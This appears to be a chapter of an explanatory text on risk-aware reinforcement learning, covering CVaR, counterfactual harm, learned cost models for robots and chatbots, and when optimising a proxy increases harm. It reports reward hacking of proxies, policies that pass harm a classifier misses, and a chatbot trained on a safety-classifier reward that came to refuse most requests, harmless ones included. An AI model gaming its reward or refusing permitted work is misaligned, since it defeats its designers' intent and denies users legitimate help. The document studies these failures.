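For policy B with α at 5%, the best y is 0, which gives 9 / 0.05 = 180 again. Once y is fixed, the program only has to minimise the average amount by which the cost exceeds y, and it can learn from every episode. The robot's state has to include the cost so far, because the effect of any further cost depends on it. With y at 10, a further cost of 5 keeps the total below y if the robot has incurred 2 so far, but takes it 4 above y if the robot has incurred 9.

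In its plain form, this method gives the robot no feedback until the episode ends. Luo and Delage review one remedy, which caps the running return at the threshold and rewards each step by the change in the capped value. Their own method adds a term based on quantiles of the return, which the program can learn from all the data. They report that it learned from far fewer episodes than the common method and consistently outperformed the other methods they tried. Wang (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a version that learns from one continuous run, for problems with finitely many states and actions.

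None of these methods changes what the cost measures, so a robot trained on the CVaR of its time near workers would still take the fast route past the blind corner.

### Getting a risk function from an expert

CVaR can also mislead when a large loss isn't what people fear. Di Castro, Oren and Mannor (2019), in *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a gambler who wins or loses a dollar on each fair coin toss and has to stop when the money runs out. Take one gambler with $1 and another with $20, and let each play for up to ten tosses:

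| Starting money | Chance of going broke | Variance of final money | Average loss in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 75% | 4.2 | $1 |
| $20 | 0% | 10 | $6.50 |

Variance and CVaR both rate the richer gambler as the one at greater risk, because the poorer one has so little left to lose.

Di Castro and colleagues suggest starting from the event that matters, here going broke within a set number of tosses. They took the probability of that event for each starting sum, simulated many games, and fitted a curve relating this probability to how far the gambler's winnings differed from their expected value. They call this *risk-shaping*, by analogy with reward shaping, and present it as a way for a domain expert to understand and approximate the right risk function. The procedure works well for the gambler because the true risk is known in every state. A factory safety engineer can name the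 event to avoid, but probably can't say how likely it is for every position of the robot and the workers.

Experts can also show what they consider risky through demonstrations. The method in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) infers risk from the areas people avoid and the detours they make. People also avoid things that are merely unpleasant, such as puddles, so the inferred risk map may include those too.

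### What an ordinary reward can't express

Building the aversion to disasters into the reward itself would be simpler. Economists model risk aversion with a concave utility function, in which each extra unit counts for less. This explains why most people prefer a sure $900,000 to a 50% chance of $2 million. A designer might hope to find a per-step reward whose total over an episode is a concave function of the original return.

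Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that no such reward exists in general. If two per-step rewards rank every possible sequence of states and actions in the same order by return, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return must equal the other times a positive constant, plus a constant, which rules out any curved transformation of the return.

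The theorem doesn't cover CVaR directly, but a small example shows that CVaR has the same problem. Policy A does 10 units of harm in every episode, and policy C does 50 units in one episode out of 100, so the worst 5% of episodes average 10 for both. If the robot tosses a coin before each episode to choose a policy, then in 1,000 episodes about 5 do 50 units of harm and 500 do 10, so the worst 50 average 14. By CVaR, the coin toss is worse than either policy alone, but under any ordinary reward that gave A and C the same expected return, the coin toss would have that return too.

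There are three ways around the theorem. For any fixed deterministic policy, some reward makes that policy optimal, but the designer would need to know the policy already. A reward can also express a nonlinear function of return in a particular environment, but it may fail in a different one. Adding the accumulated cost to the state, as CVaR methods do, changes the problem so that the theorem is no longer an obstacle.

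Skalse and Abate found similar limits for designers with several goals. Apart from trivial cases, a single reward can rank all policies as the designer intends only if the goals are combined as a weighted sum of their separate rewards. This rules out cost limits and a strict priority for safety over deliveries. Instructions about what *could* happen, such as "always be able to return to the depot", are also hard to express. A designer who knows the factory's layout can write a reward for this one by listing the places from which the depot is reachable, but no single reward expresses it in every factory.

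### Harm compared with not acting

Of 100 patients with a disease, 50 survive untreated. One treatment saves 30 of the other 50 and kills nobody. A second treatment saves 45 of them but kills 15 patients who would have lived. Both leave 80 patients alive, so any objective that depends only on how many patients survive, including CVaR, scores them equally.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a similar pair of treatments and argue that doctors would favour the one that never harms a patient. They define the harm of an action by comparing each person's outcome with the outcome that person would have had under a default action, counting only the losses:

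harm = average of max(0, outcome under the default − actual outcome).

With survival scored as 1, death as 0 and no treatment as the default, the first treatment has a harm of 0 and the second has a harm of 0.15.

Penalising counterfactual harm differs from risk aversion. In another example, an assistant manages Alice's investment and can make a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever the market does. An assistant that penalises variance never makes that trade. If the penalty is large enough, it cancels the investment instead, because it treats the market's ups and downs as effects of its own actions. An assistant that penalises counterfactual harm never lowers her expected return.

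Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, brought the idea into reinforcement learning. At each step, their learner receives

outcome − β × harm rate,

where the harm rate is the probability that the chosen action gives a worse outcome than a *reference action* would have given in the same state, and β sets the price of harm. For the patients, with β at 1, the first treatment scores 0.8, the second scores 0.65 and no treatment scores 0.5. With β above 2, no treatment scores higher than the second treatment, although 30 more patients die without it. The harm rate also counts a headache the same as a death. Li and colleagues offer an alternative that penalises the average size of the loss.

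### Choosing the reference action

"Not acting" is easy to define for a pill but not for a moving robot. If the robot is compared with one parked in the depot, every injury it causes counts as harm. If it is compared with the forklift driver it replaced, an injury counts only when the driver would have avoided it. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo or standard medical practice as possible defaults. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) uses a human expert working without the system as the basis for comparison.

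Li and colleagues' definition also compares only the immediate outcomes at each step, so it can miss harm that a robot's earlier action made unavoidable. Suppose the robot speeds up in an aisle and three seconds later can't avoid hitting a worker. Speeding up hurt nobody at the time, and by the time of the collision, braking would have hurt the worker just as badly, so neither step counts as harm relative to braking. Comparing whole deliveries under the two policies would fix this but would require predicting much more about what would have happened.

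Harm comparisons can be inconsistent when the reference changes. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives a constructed tuberculosis example with six possible outcomes, from death to a full cure. Strong antibiotics harm at most half of the patients compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics harm at most half compared with strong ones, but weak antibiotics harm at least two-thirds compared with no treatment. A hospital that updated its reference after each trial could adopt strong antibiotics, then weak ones, and end up worse by its own standard than when it started. Keeping one reference, as in Li and colleagues' basic method, avoids this problem.

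Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare treatments by the average utility of their outcomes, which gives a consistent ranking and can be measured in an ordinary trial. But the two treatments in the earlier example have the same average utility, and Richens and colleagues set out to avoid rating them as equal.

### What the data can show

Each patient in a trial is either treated or untreated, so the trial can't show who would have had a different outcome in the other group. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) calculates how much even a perfect trial can reveal about harm. If 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with treatment, the results are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 20% of patients dying from the treatment when they would have survived without it. The upper limit is the smaller of the 50% who would survive untreated and the 20% who would die when treated.

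Knowing more about the patients narrows the range for how many the treatment could harm. Suppose a blood test splits them into two equal groups. In one, treatment raises survival from 90% to 100%, so it harms nobody. In the other, it raises survival from 10% to 60%, so it harms at most 10% of that group. The upper limit on the share of all patients harmed falls from 20% to 5%.

Li and colleagues get a single number by assuming how the two outcomes are related. In their main example, both outcomes follow bell curves with a correlation ρ, and the harm rate is

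Φ[(m′ − m) / √(s² + s′² − 2ρss′)],

where m and s are the average and standard deviation of the outcome under the chosen action, m′ and s′ are the same for the reference action, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the chosen action averages 6 and the reference averages 5, with a standard deviation of 2 for both. The harm rate is 36% if ρ is 0, 31% if it is 0.5, and 13% if it is 0.9. At a perfect correlation of 1 it is zero. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't determine ρ and recommend trying a range of values.

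They tested the method on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each with 60 monthly records. The learner chose among four groups of drug combinations, one of which served as the reference, so harm here means doing worse than on another regimen. These are the estimates for policies trained with ρ at 0.5:

| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment in the records | 3.35 | 38% |
| Trained on outcome only | 6.06 | 27% |
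| Harm penalty, β = 3 | 5.32 | 13% |
| Harm penalty, β = 7 | 4.90 | 7% |

The larger penalty cut the harm rate by about three-quarters and the outcome by 19%. Li and colleagues describe the result as much safer without compromising effectiveness, which seems generous given the 19% drop. The harm rates are estimates from the same formula, not observed injuries. For the policies that ignore harm, the published rates are identical at ρ = 0, 0.5 and 1, although the formula should give different values. This suggests that the evaluation used one fixed correlation. If so, the table doesn't show how much the harm estimates depend on the correlation.

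Of the three additions to a danger score, only counterfactual harm needs information a designer is unlikely to have. Engineers can fit injury curves to accident records, and they can run enough episodes in a fast simulator to estimate CVaR, at least for simulated costs. But more records of real deliveries would not show what would have happened to the same worker under a different policy.

A designer can answer that question for simulated workers by running a delivery, rerunning it with the same random numbers and the reference policy in control, and checking whether the worker gets hurt both times. The answer still depends on how the simulated worker reacts to a robot that behaves differently. Two simulators could both reproduce the injury rates of the old and new robots but give different answers about which workers the new robot harmed.

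## Learning the risk signal from people or from a safety classifier

A factory safety engineer may be unable to write a formula for danger, but can usually watch two recordings of a robot and say which was more dangerous. Researchers can collect such judgements for a sample of situations, train a neural network to reproduce them, and use the network's output as a risk signal that serves as a cost. The signal can then cover harms unrelated to distance or speed, such as a badly stacked load or a harmful answer from a chatbot.

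### Labels and comparisons

In the simplest case, an engineer labels each delivery as safe or unsafe, and a network learns to predict the label. A label for a whole delivery doesn't show which moment was dangerous, but labelling every moment takes far longer. *TraCeS* (2025) learns a cost for each time step from labels on whole episodes.

For comparisons, the usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each situation a score and assumes that

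probability that people judge A riskier than B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

If A scores 1 point higher than B, people should pick A about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices people made.

Only differences between scores affect these predictions, so scores of −1 and 1 fit the data as well as 4 and 6. This doesn't affect ranking, but it does affect whether behaviour meets a cost limit. Suppose the limit on average cost is 3 and the robot meets both situations equally often. The same behaviour is within the limit with the first pair of scores, which average 0, but exceeds it with the second, which average 5. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) raises this objection to using plain comparison models in constrained reinforcement learning.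 Designers therefore need something else to fix the scale, such as labels.

### Driving risk learned from crash recordings

Li and colleagues, who tested three hand-designed metrics on the 100-Car recordings, also used those recordings to learn a risk score. They didn't ask anyone to compare situations. Instead, they assumed that

- in a sequence that ends in a crash or near-crash, a later moment is riskier than an earlier one;
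- any moment in such a sequence is riskier than any moment in an uneventful one;
- a situation becomes riskier if a single quantity changes for the worse, such as a smaller gap or a higher closing speed.

The second assumption may not hold for the first few seconds of a crash sequence, before anything has gone wrong. A network learned from about 10,000 such pairs, using 13 numbers that describe the two vehicles' sizes and relative motion. Moments of impact were given a fixed high score to set the scale.

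The table shows average false alarms when each score has to catch at least 90% of the dangerous sequences, and the average warning time when at least 90% of alarms have to be correct:

| Score | False alarms, 100-Car | False alarms, SHRP2 | Warning, 100-Car | Warning, SHRP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hand-designed metrics | 16–20% | 48–56% | 2.9–3.5 s | 0.8–2.1 s |
| Learned from normal driving | 17% | 24% | 3.5 s | 2.6 s |
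| Learned from comparisons | 3% | 14% | 4.3 s | 6.0 s |

The comparison network was trained without SHRP2 data, so its lead on that dataset is encouraging. On the 100-Car recordings, a weighted mix of two existing scores, with weights fitted to the same comparisons, did nearly as well as the network at a false alarm rate of about 4%. Engineers might prefer the mix because they can read its weights.

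Factories have no recordings of crashes, so they would struggle to copy this method. When Li and colleagues trained the network on simulated traffic alone, it raised false alarms in about 80% of the safe sequences. Adding simulated pairs to a small set of real ones reduced false alarms from about 29% to 17%, but adding them to a large set made almost no difference.

The study tested the score only as a collision warning and did not train a car on it, so how well it would work as a reward is unknown.

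### A physical rule with a learned correction

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, kept a physical rule and let a network adjust it within limits. Their rule gives the time a vehicle needs to stay safe:

required time = reaction time + closing speed / available braking + a margin for uncertainty.

With a reaction time of 1 second, a closing speed of 10 m/s, braking of 5 m/s² and a margin of 0.5 seconds, the required time is 3.5 seconds. The network can adjust the typical required time to anywhere from half to twice this value, here 1.75 to 7 seconds. It also learns to estimate when a critical event (a collision or unusually hard braking or swerving) will occur. The program combines the two estimates into a risk between 0 and 1.

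A final learned correction can then raise or lower the estimated risk. The correction is also limited, but loosely enough that it can raise an estimate of 10% to 45%.

Luo and colleagues used 8,279 four-second driving clips and kept 1,656 for testing. Their score ranked a clip with a collision as riskier than one without 79% of the time. The best version of time to collision did so 69% of the time, and responsibility-sensitive safety 53%. Without the learned corrections, the physical rule combined with the event timing reached 73%.

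Luo and colleagues designed the score to evaluate trajectories, and it would need changes to serve as a reward. It uses the recorded future of everyone involved, so, like post-encroachment time, it is known only afterwards. It also combines the risks from different road users as if they were independent, so ten workers at 5% each would give a total risk of 40%, more than a single worker at 30%. Luo and colleagues therefore compare only trajectories with the same surrounding traffic.

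In one test, they shifted a car's path sideways from a collision to 6 m of clearance. A rule based on time to collision jumped from its highest value to its lowest within 2 cm, while their score changed smoothly. Smooth changes are easier to learn from, but the score moved by at most 0.19 over the whole range. If a delivery earned a reward of 1, a penalty equal to this score would hardly discourage a collision.

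### Separate cost models for chatbots

Distance is no use for judging text, so chatbot developers rely heavily on learned judgements. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The state is the user's prompt, and the action is the whole answer. A single overall comparison combines judgements of helpfulness and harm, which can conflict. For example, a detailed answer to someone planning a crime is both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal.

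In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had workers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The workers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked pairs of answers, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A reward model was trained on the helpfulness rankings, and a *cost model* on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The labels pushed the cost of harmful answers above zero and that of safe answers below it, so zero marked the boundary between them. Training then maximised reward while an adjustable multiplier kept the average cost within a limit.

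Workers also agreed more often when asked about helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% of the time) than when asked for one overall preference (62%). On test data, a cost model trained on all three rounds of data matched the safety labels 86% of the time and the rankings 70%. Over those rounds, the share of harmful answers to the test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%. Dai and colleagues also tried subtracting the cost from the reward at a fixed weight, which they call reward shaping, although it isn't potential-based. As judged by GPT-4, none of the seven weights they tried balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as their main method.

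A limit on average cost lets safe answers offset harmful ones. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 cancel one with a cost of 9. Dai and colleagues wanted to limit the cost of every answer, but settled for the average because the stricter limit was hard to enforce. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that either require the limit to hold with high confidence or constrain the whole distribution of costs.

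Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to learning harm from comparisons at all. Even when both answers are safe, the cost model has to score one as more harmful. Comparisons also outnumber labels, since five answers to a prompt yield ten comparisons but five labels. In a constructed example with five answers, the comparisons pushed the cost of a safe answer above zero. They also found that Dai and colleagues' cost model was too sensitive to words such as "dangerous" in harmless answers.

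Their own cost model learned from labels alone and matched human judgements about 92% of the time. But Dai and colleagues had tried a plain safety classifier as the cost and found it much less effective at reducing harm. The two groups used different data and classifiers, so it is unclear which approach is better in general.

Labels also depend on how harm is defined. Pandit and colleagues labelled any information that could assist misuse as unsafe, whatever the user intended. The classifier in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has a third label, "controversial", for cases where policies differ. Its F1 accuracy scores on two benchmarks were 91 and 68 out of 100 when these cases were treated as unsafe, and 75 and 80 when they were treated as safe.

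### Refusing everything

A chatbot can avoid harm by refusing every request, much as a robot can by staying in the depot. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an experiment in which a small language model received a reward of 1 when a safety classifier rated its output as safe, and 0 otherwise. The model's refusal rate rose from 13% to 97%, and a different classifier rated all its answers as safe. About 90% of the test requests were harmful, but if the refusal rate covers the whole test set, the model must also have refused at least 64% of the harmless ones.

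A second reward scored helpfulness but capped the score at −5 for a refusal and −10 for an unsafe answer. With this reward, the model refused only 5% of requests, and the other classifier still rated 98% of its answers as safe. A large language model acting as judge rated 87% as safe.

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a similar reward. An unsafe answer earns nothing, however helpful, and a safe but unhelpful answer earns little. Suggesting a safe alternative to a dangerous request can still earn a high reward. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trains a model to reason through a risky request without stopping early and still give a safe final answer.

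The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) still reports a trade-off between reducing unnecessary refusals and handling harmful requests safely. Making the model used for safety training five times larger nearly halved unnecessary refusals, but its pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%.

### Why low error on the training data is not enough

Suppose engineers label situations recorded from last year's cautious robot, and the shortcut past the blind corner makes up one in 10,000 of them. On a risk scale from 0 (perfectly safe) to 1 (extremely dangerous), a learned reward could rate the shortcut 0 when it should be 1 and be exactly right everywhere else. Its average error on the recorded data would be only 0.0001, but a robot trained on this reward would use the shortcut, where the error is 1, on every delivery.

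A reward model can have low average error on its training data and still produce a policy with high regret, which Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) call *error-regret mismatch*. *Regret* is how far a policy's true return falls short of the best possible, scaled so that the worst possible policy has a regret of 1. The mismatch arises because training moves the policy away from the data that the reward model learned from. It moves the policy toward behavior with high predicted reward, including behavior for which the prediction is high only because it is wrong. Such behavior can be rare in the data, so errors on it hardly affect the average error.

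They call a set of training data safe if every reward model with an average error below ε on that data leads to a policy with regret below some tolerated level L. If the data include every combination of state and action, a small enough ε always makes them safe. However, ε has to shrink in proportion to the share of the rarest combination. At best, their guarantee requires

ε < share of the rarest combination × L / √2.

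If the rarest combination makes up one millionth of the data and the tolerated regret is 0.1, the error ε must be below about 0.00000007. No realistic test set could confirm an error that small.

For any fixed ε, the data are unsafe if some bad policy stays entirely within situations that make up less than ε of them. No data can be safe if there are enough bad policies, no two of which visit the same situation. With ε at 1%, for example, 100 such policies are enough, because their shares of the data add up to at most 100%, so they can't all be above 1%. Chatbots may well meet this condition, since a harmful answer can come in many styles and languages.

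Developers usually penalise a language model for moving far from a reference policy, the model as it was before this training. Fluri and colleagues proved that this penalty doesn't remove the problem if the reference policy makes some bad answers unlikely enough. The reward model learns from the reference policy's answers, so those bad answers hardly ever appear in its training data.

These worst-case results prove that a reward model can have low error and still lead to a bad policy, but not that ordinary training would produce such a model. Fluri and colleagues note that neural networks often do better than the worst case, and they describe their theorems as weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. Experiments are needed to measure how often the mismatch happens in practice.

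### A safety classifier's probability as reward

In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (November 2026), Lee, Moon and colleagues trained language models on the output of Jev, a commercial safety classifier that estimates the probability that an answer is harmful. Developers can accept Jev's classification when its confidence is high and send uncertain cases to a stronger judge. Lee and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 93%, so an answer passes without further checks if its estimated probability of harm is below 7%.

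The first test compared Jev with human labels. Of 267 harmful answers in a public test set, Jev confidently judged 30 (11%) harmless. It never confidently flagged a harmless answer, so all its confident errors would reward harm. A newer version made 29 such errors and again had no confident false alarms.

Two open classifiers, set to refer the same proportion of answers to the stronger judge, missed 29 and 33 of the harmful answers. Jev also missed 15 and 16 of these, respectively, compared with about three if the errors had been independent. A second classifier would therefore add less protection than its accuracy suggests. Raising Jev's threshold to 99% reduced confident misses to 1.9% of harmful answers, but sent 63% of all answers to the stronger judge.

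Lee and colleagues then trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On harmful prompts, the reward was 1 minus the probability of harm that Jev assigned. On other prompts, the models lost reward for refusing and, in some runs, gained reward for being helpful. Two reference judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss, scored the answers only to measure results, not to train the models.

The analysis depends on the difference between two numbers. The *share* is the fraction of harmful answers that Jev confidently passes. The *amount* is the number of those passed answers divided by all answers to harmful prompts. These counts are invented:

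| | Before training | After training, case A | After training, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful prompts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful answers | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Harmful answers confidently passed | 10 | 6 | 18 |
| Share | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Amount | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The share triples in both cases. In case A, both kinds of harm fell, but the harm that the classifier can detect fell faster than the harm it can't. In case B, the model produced more undetected harm than before training. The share alone can't distinguish them, and judging by the total number of harmful answers, both would look like improvements.

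The 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward looked like case A. With Qwen3Guard as the reference, the amount fell in all 11 runs, significantly in seven, and the share rose in nine. In the main Llama run, the amount fell from 1.48% to 0.54% and the share rose from 14% to 18%. With gpt-oss as the reference, the amount fell in 10 of the 11 runs.

The result changed when Lee and colleagues turned the probability into a yes-or-no reward, giving the model 1 if the probability of harm was below 50% and 0 otherwise. They tried this only on Llama, where the amount rose in both runs, from 2.4% to 3.9% and from 2.0% to 3.7%, as in case B.

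The training algorithm may explain part of this. It compares eight answers to the same prompt, so it learns nothing when all eight earn the same reward. On harmful prompts, this happened in 92% of the groups of eight with the yes-or-no reward, compared with 70% to 75% with the probability as the reward. When the yes-or-no rewards did differ, they differed by much more than the probabilities did, so most of the learning came from a few comparisons.

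The choice of classifier also mattered. When Lee and colleagues used the probability from WildGuard, one of the open classifiers, the amount stayed flat as measured by Qwen3Guard but rose in both runs as measured by gpt-oss. One of those increases, from 0.95% to 2.01%, was significant. A single reference judge can therefore miss the problem.

### The cost in refusals and helpfulness

Lee and colleagues also ran standard benchmarks. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful, so refusals there are mistakes. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on ordinary instructions. Where a cell has two figures, they come from two training runs:

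| Model and reward | Harmful requests met | Harmless requests refused | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 28.7% | 28.7% | (50%) |
| Llama, probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Llama, yes-or-no | 16.3%, 16.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| Llama, probability and helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| Qwen, original | 24.0% | 17.9% | (50%) |
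| Qwen, probability | 5.3%, 4.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
| Qwen, probability and helpfulness | 2.7%, 11.7% | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44.1%, 46.5% |

The probability reward made both models much safer on HarmBench, for about $2 of classifier calls per run, but it made their answers worse. Llama's answers also shrank from an average of 444 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 183 and 283. Adding a helpfulness reward solved this for Llama and mostly for Qwen. But over-refusal remained high in several runs, and Lee and colleagues list it as an open issue.

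The yes-or-no reward looks acceptable on these benchmarks alone. After training, Llama complied with fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones, even though the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed grew. Runs that differed only in random seed gave very different results, so two runs per setting are too few to rank the rewards precisely.

### What the human audit found

Two annotators labelled 200 answers from the last 50 training steps of two Llama runs that used the probability reward. The sample included 60 answers that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for eight of those 60 (13.3%). Lee and colleagues conclude that the reference judges overstate undetected harm seven- to ninefold. Counting an answer as harmful if either annotator thought so raises the share from 13.3% to 33.3%.

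The two annotators agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.21 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Although they used the same guidelines, they never both labelled the same confidently passed answer as harmful. When they disagreed, one designated annotator's label was final.

This makes another finding hard to interpret. Jev confidently passed ten answers whose final label was "harmful", and two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught only one. The stronger models may miss the same kinds of harm as Jev, or they may have agreed with the other annotator. Lee and colleagues accept that these answers are borderline cases that people also find unclear.

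The audit can't confirm that undetected harm fell during training, because it sampled only the end of training. The finding that it fell depends on the reference judges, and harm that both they and Jev miss isn't counted in either the share or the amount.

In the factory, a learned signal would let safety staff penalise a badly stacked load, or a robot that startles people, by labelling examples instead of inventing a formula. The signal would still be a proxy, and its errors would be harder to foresee. An engineer can predict from a distance formula that it will fail at a blind corner, but would need to test a learned signal, and the robot trained on it, to find the signal's errors.

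## Predicting when optimising a proxy will increase harm

A designer would like to know before training whether optimising a risk signal will make the robot safer or more dangerous, but checking the signal against ordinary driving isn't enough to tell. Suppose, with invented figures, that a factory robot divides its time among three places. In the busy aisle, it is on average 2 m from the nearest worker and causes 10 injuries per million hours. In the quiet aisle, the figures are 6 m and 2 injuries. On the back route, where it passes a blind corner at full speed, they are 10 m and 30 injuries.

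| Policy | Busy aisle | Quiet aisle | Back route | Distance score | Injuries per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 49% | 1% | 4.0 m | 6.3 |
| Cautious | 10% | 89% | 1% | 5.6 m | 3.1 |
| Highest distance score | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 m | 30 |

Under the ordinary policy, the distance score predicts injuries quite well. Its correlation with safety (the negative of the injury rate) is 0.67. The cautious policy improves both the score and safety, but the policy with the highest possible score causes almost five times as many injuries as the ordinary one. The designer could easily miss this in the robot's records, because the robot spends only 1% of its time on the back route under the ordinary policy.

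### Proxies that no policy can exploit

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *hackable* if some change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return, and *unhackable* otherwise. The distance score is hackable because switching from the ordinary policy to the last one in the table raises both the score and the injury rate.

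The main example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom is unhackable, because the robot can never increase its proxy reward by cleaning fewer rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If the rooms' true values are instead 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that rewards all three equally is unhackable, but it becomes hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above cleaning only the kitchen.

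The cleaning robot has only eight possible policies, but most trained robots can choose each action with any probability, and almost no proxy is safe for such robots. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set of policies has room for small changes in every direction, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same return.

The proof relies on a return being a weighted sum of the rewards for each state-action pair. Each weight is how often the policy visits that pair, with later visits discounted. Unless two rewards rank every policy identically, some small change in these weights raises one return and lowers the other. For instance, moving 1% of the robot's time from the quiet aisle to the back route raises the distance score by 4 cm and adds 0.28 injuries per million hours.

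Potential-based shaping passes this test because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A penalty that applies only below a threshold generally fails, because it ranks a robot that stays just above the threshold all day ahead of one that occasionally drops below it, even if the first robot is more dangerous overall.

### Does it matter that training reaches few policies?

A training run never tries most of the possible policies, so it may never reach two that are ranked the wrong way round. Skalse and colleagues therefore considered two smaller sets, one of policies that score close to the best and one of policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state. The impossibility result still holds for both, because each set contains policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

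For a finite list of policies, however, they found that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. For example, if every policy splits its time between the quiet aisle and the back route, any proxy that distinguishes them ranks them in either the correct order or its exact reverse.

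The three policies in the table meet the condition. A penalty for time on the back route ranks the ordinary and cautious policies equally and the third below them, so it never reverses the true order. But the penalty becomes hackable if we add a fourth policy that spends 60% of its time in the busy aisle and 40% in the quiet one. This policy beats the ordinary policy on the proxy because it avoids the back route, but it causes 6.8 injuries per million hours, compared with 6.3 for the ordinary policy.

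The objection is therefore right that a hackable proxy may never be hacked, but a designer can't guarantee that it won't be. Skalse and colleagues accept the first point and call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts complicated policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find. To use the result for finite sets of policies, however, the designer would need to list the policies before training, and nobody knows then which ones a neural network will pass through.

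### When the simulator is wrong

Even a perfect reward can favour the wrong policy if the robot trains in an inaccurate simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a simulator *exploitable* if it ranks one policy above another when their real-world ranking is the reverse. The same impossibility result shows that, given room for small changes in every direction, a simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or treats them all as equal.

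For finite lists of policies, there is no matching guarantee that a useful unexploitable simulator exists. This matters little in the paper's counterexample, because every possible simulator ranks the three policies correctly, so no imperfect one exists.

The paper also allows for small mistakes. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. The simulator and the real world can't disagree about two policies by more than ε each if 1/(1 − γ) is at most

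H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With γ at 0.99, the largest possible return is 100. Keeping disagreements within 1 requires a δ of no more than about 0.0001. Few simulators of people could meet that standard, because δ depends on the worst state. If the simulated worker always stops in one situation where a real worker always keeps walking, δ is 1 and the guarantee covers only two steps.

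### Judging a proxy by a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a definition closer to how designers work, since they usually have some ordinary behaviour in mind when they choose a proxy. It therefore requires only that the proxy have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true return than the reference policy. By this definition, the last policy in the table hacks the distance score, but the cautious one doesn't.

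They also proved a lower limit on the improvement in true return:

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r.

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how far the new policy's visits have moved from the reference policy's. It equals the ratio of the new policy's share of time in each place to the reference policy's share, averaged over the new policy's time, minus 1.

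For the cautious robot, the proxy gain is 0.77 and χ² is 0.65. The formula guarantees at least 1.2 fewer injuries per million hours, and the actual reduction is 3.2. For the robot that stays on the back route, χ² is 1/0.01 − 1 = 99. The formula allows up to 31 extra injuries, and the actual increase is 23.7.

If the reference policy never used the back route, χ² would be infinite and the formula would give no guarantee. This is reasonable, since nobody would have any evidence about what happens on that route.

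The result suggests training on

proxy return − λ√χ²,

where λ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy multiplied by √(1 − r²). The weaker the correlation, the more the robot loses by departing from ordinary behaviour. A program can't calculate χ² exactly for a complicated robot, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimated it with a second network, which learns to tell the trained policy's states and actions from the reference policy's.

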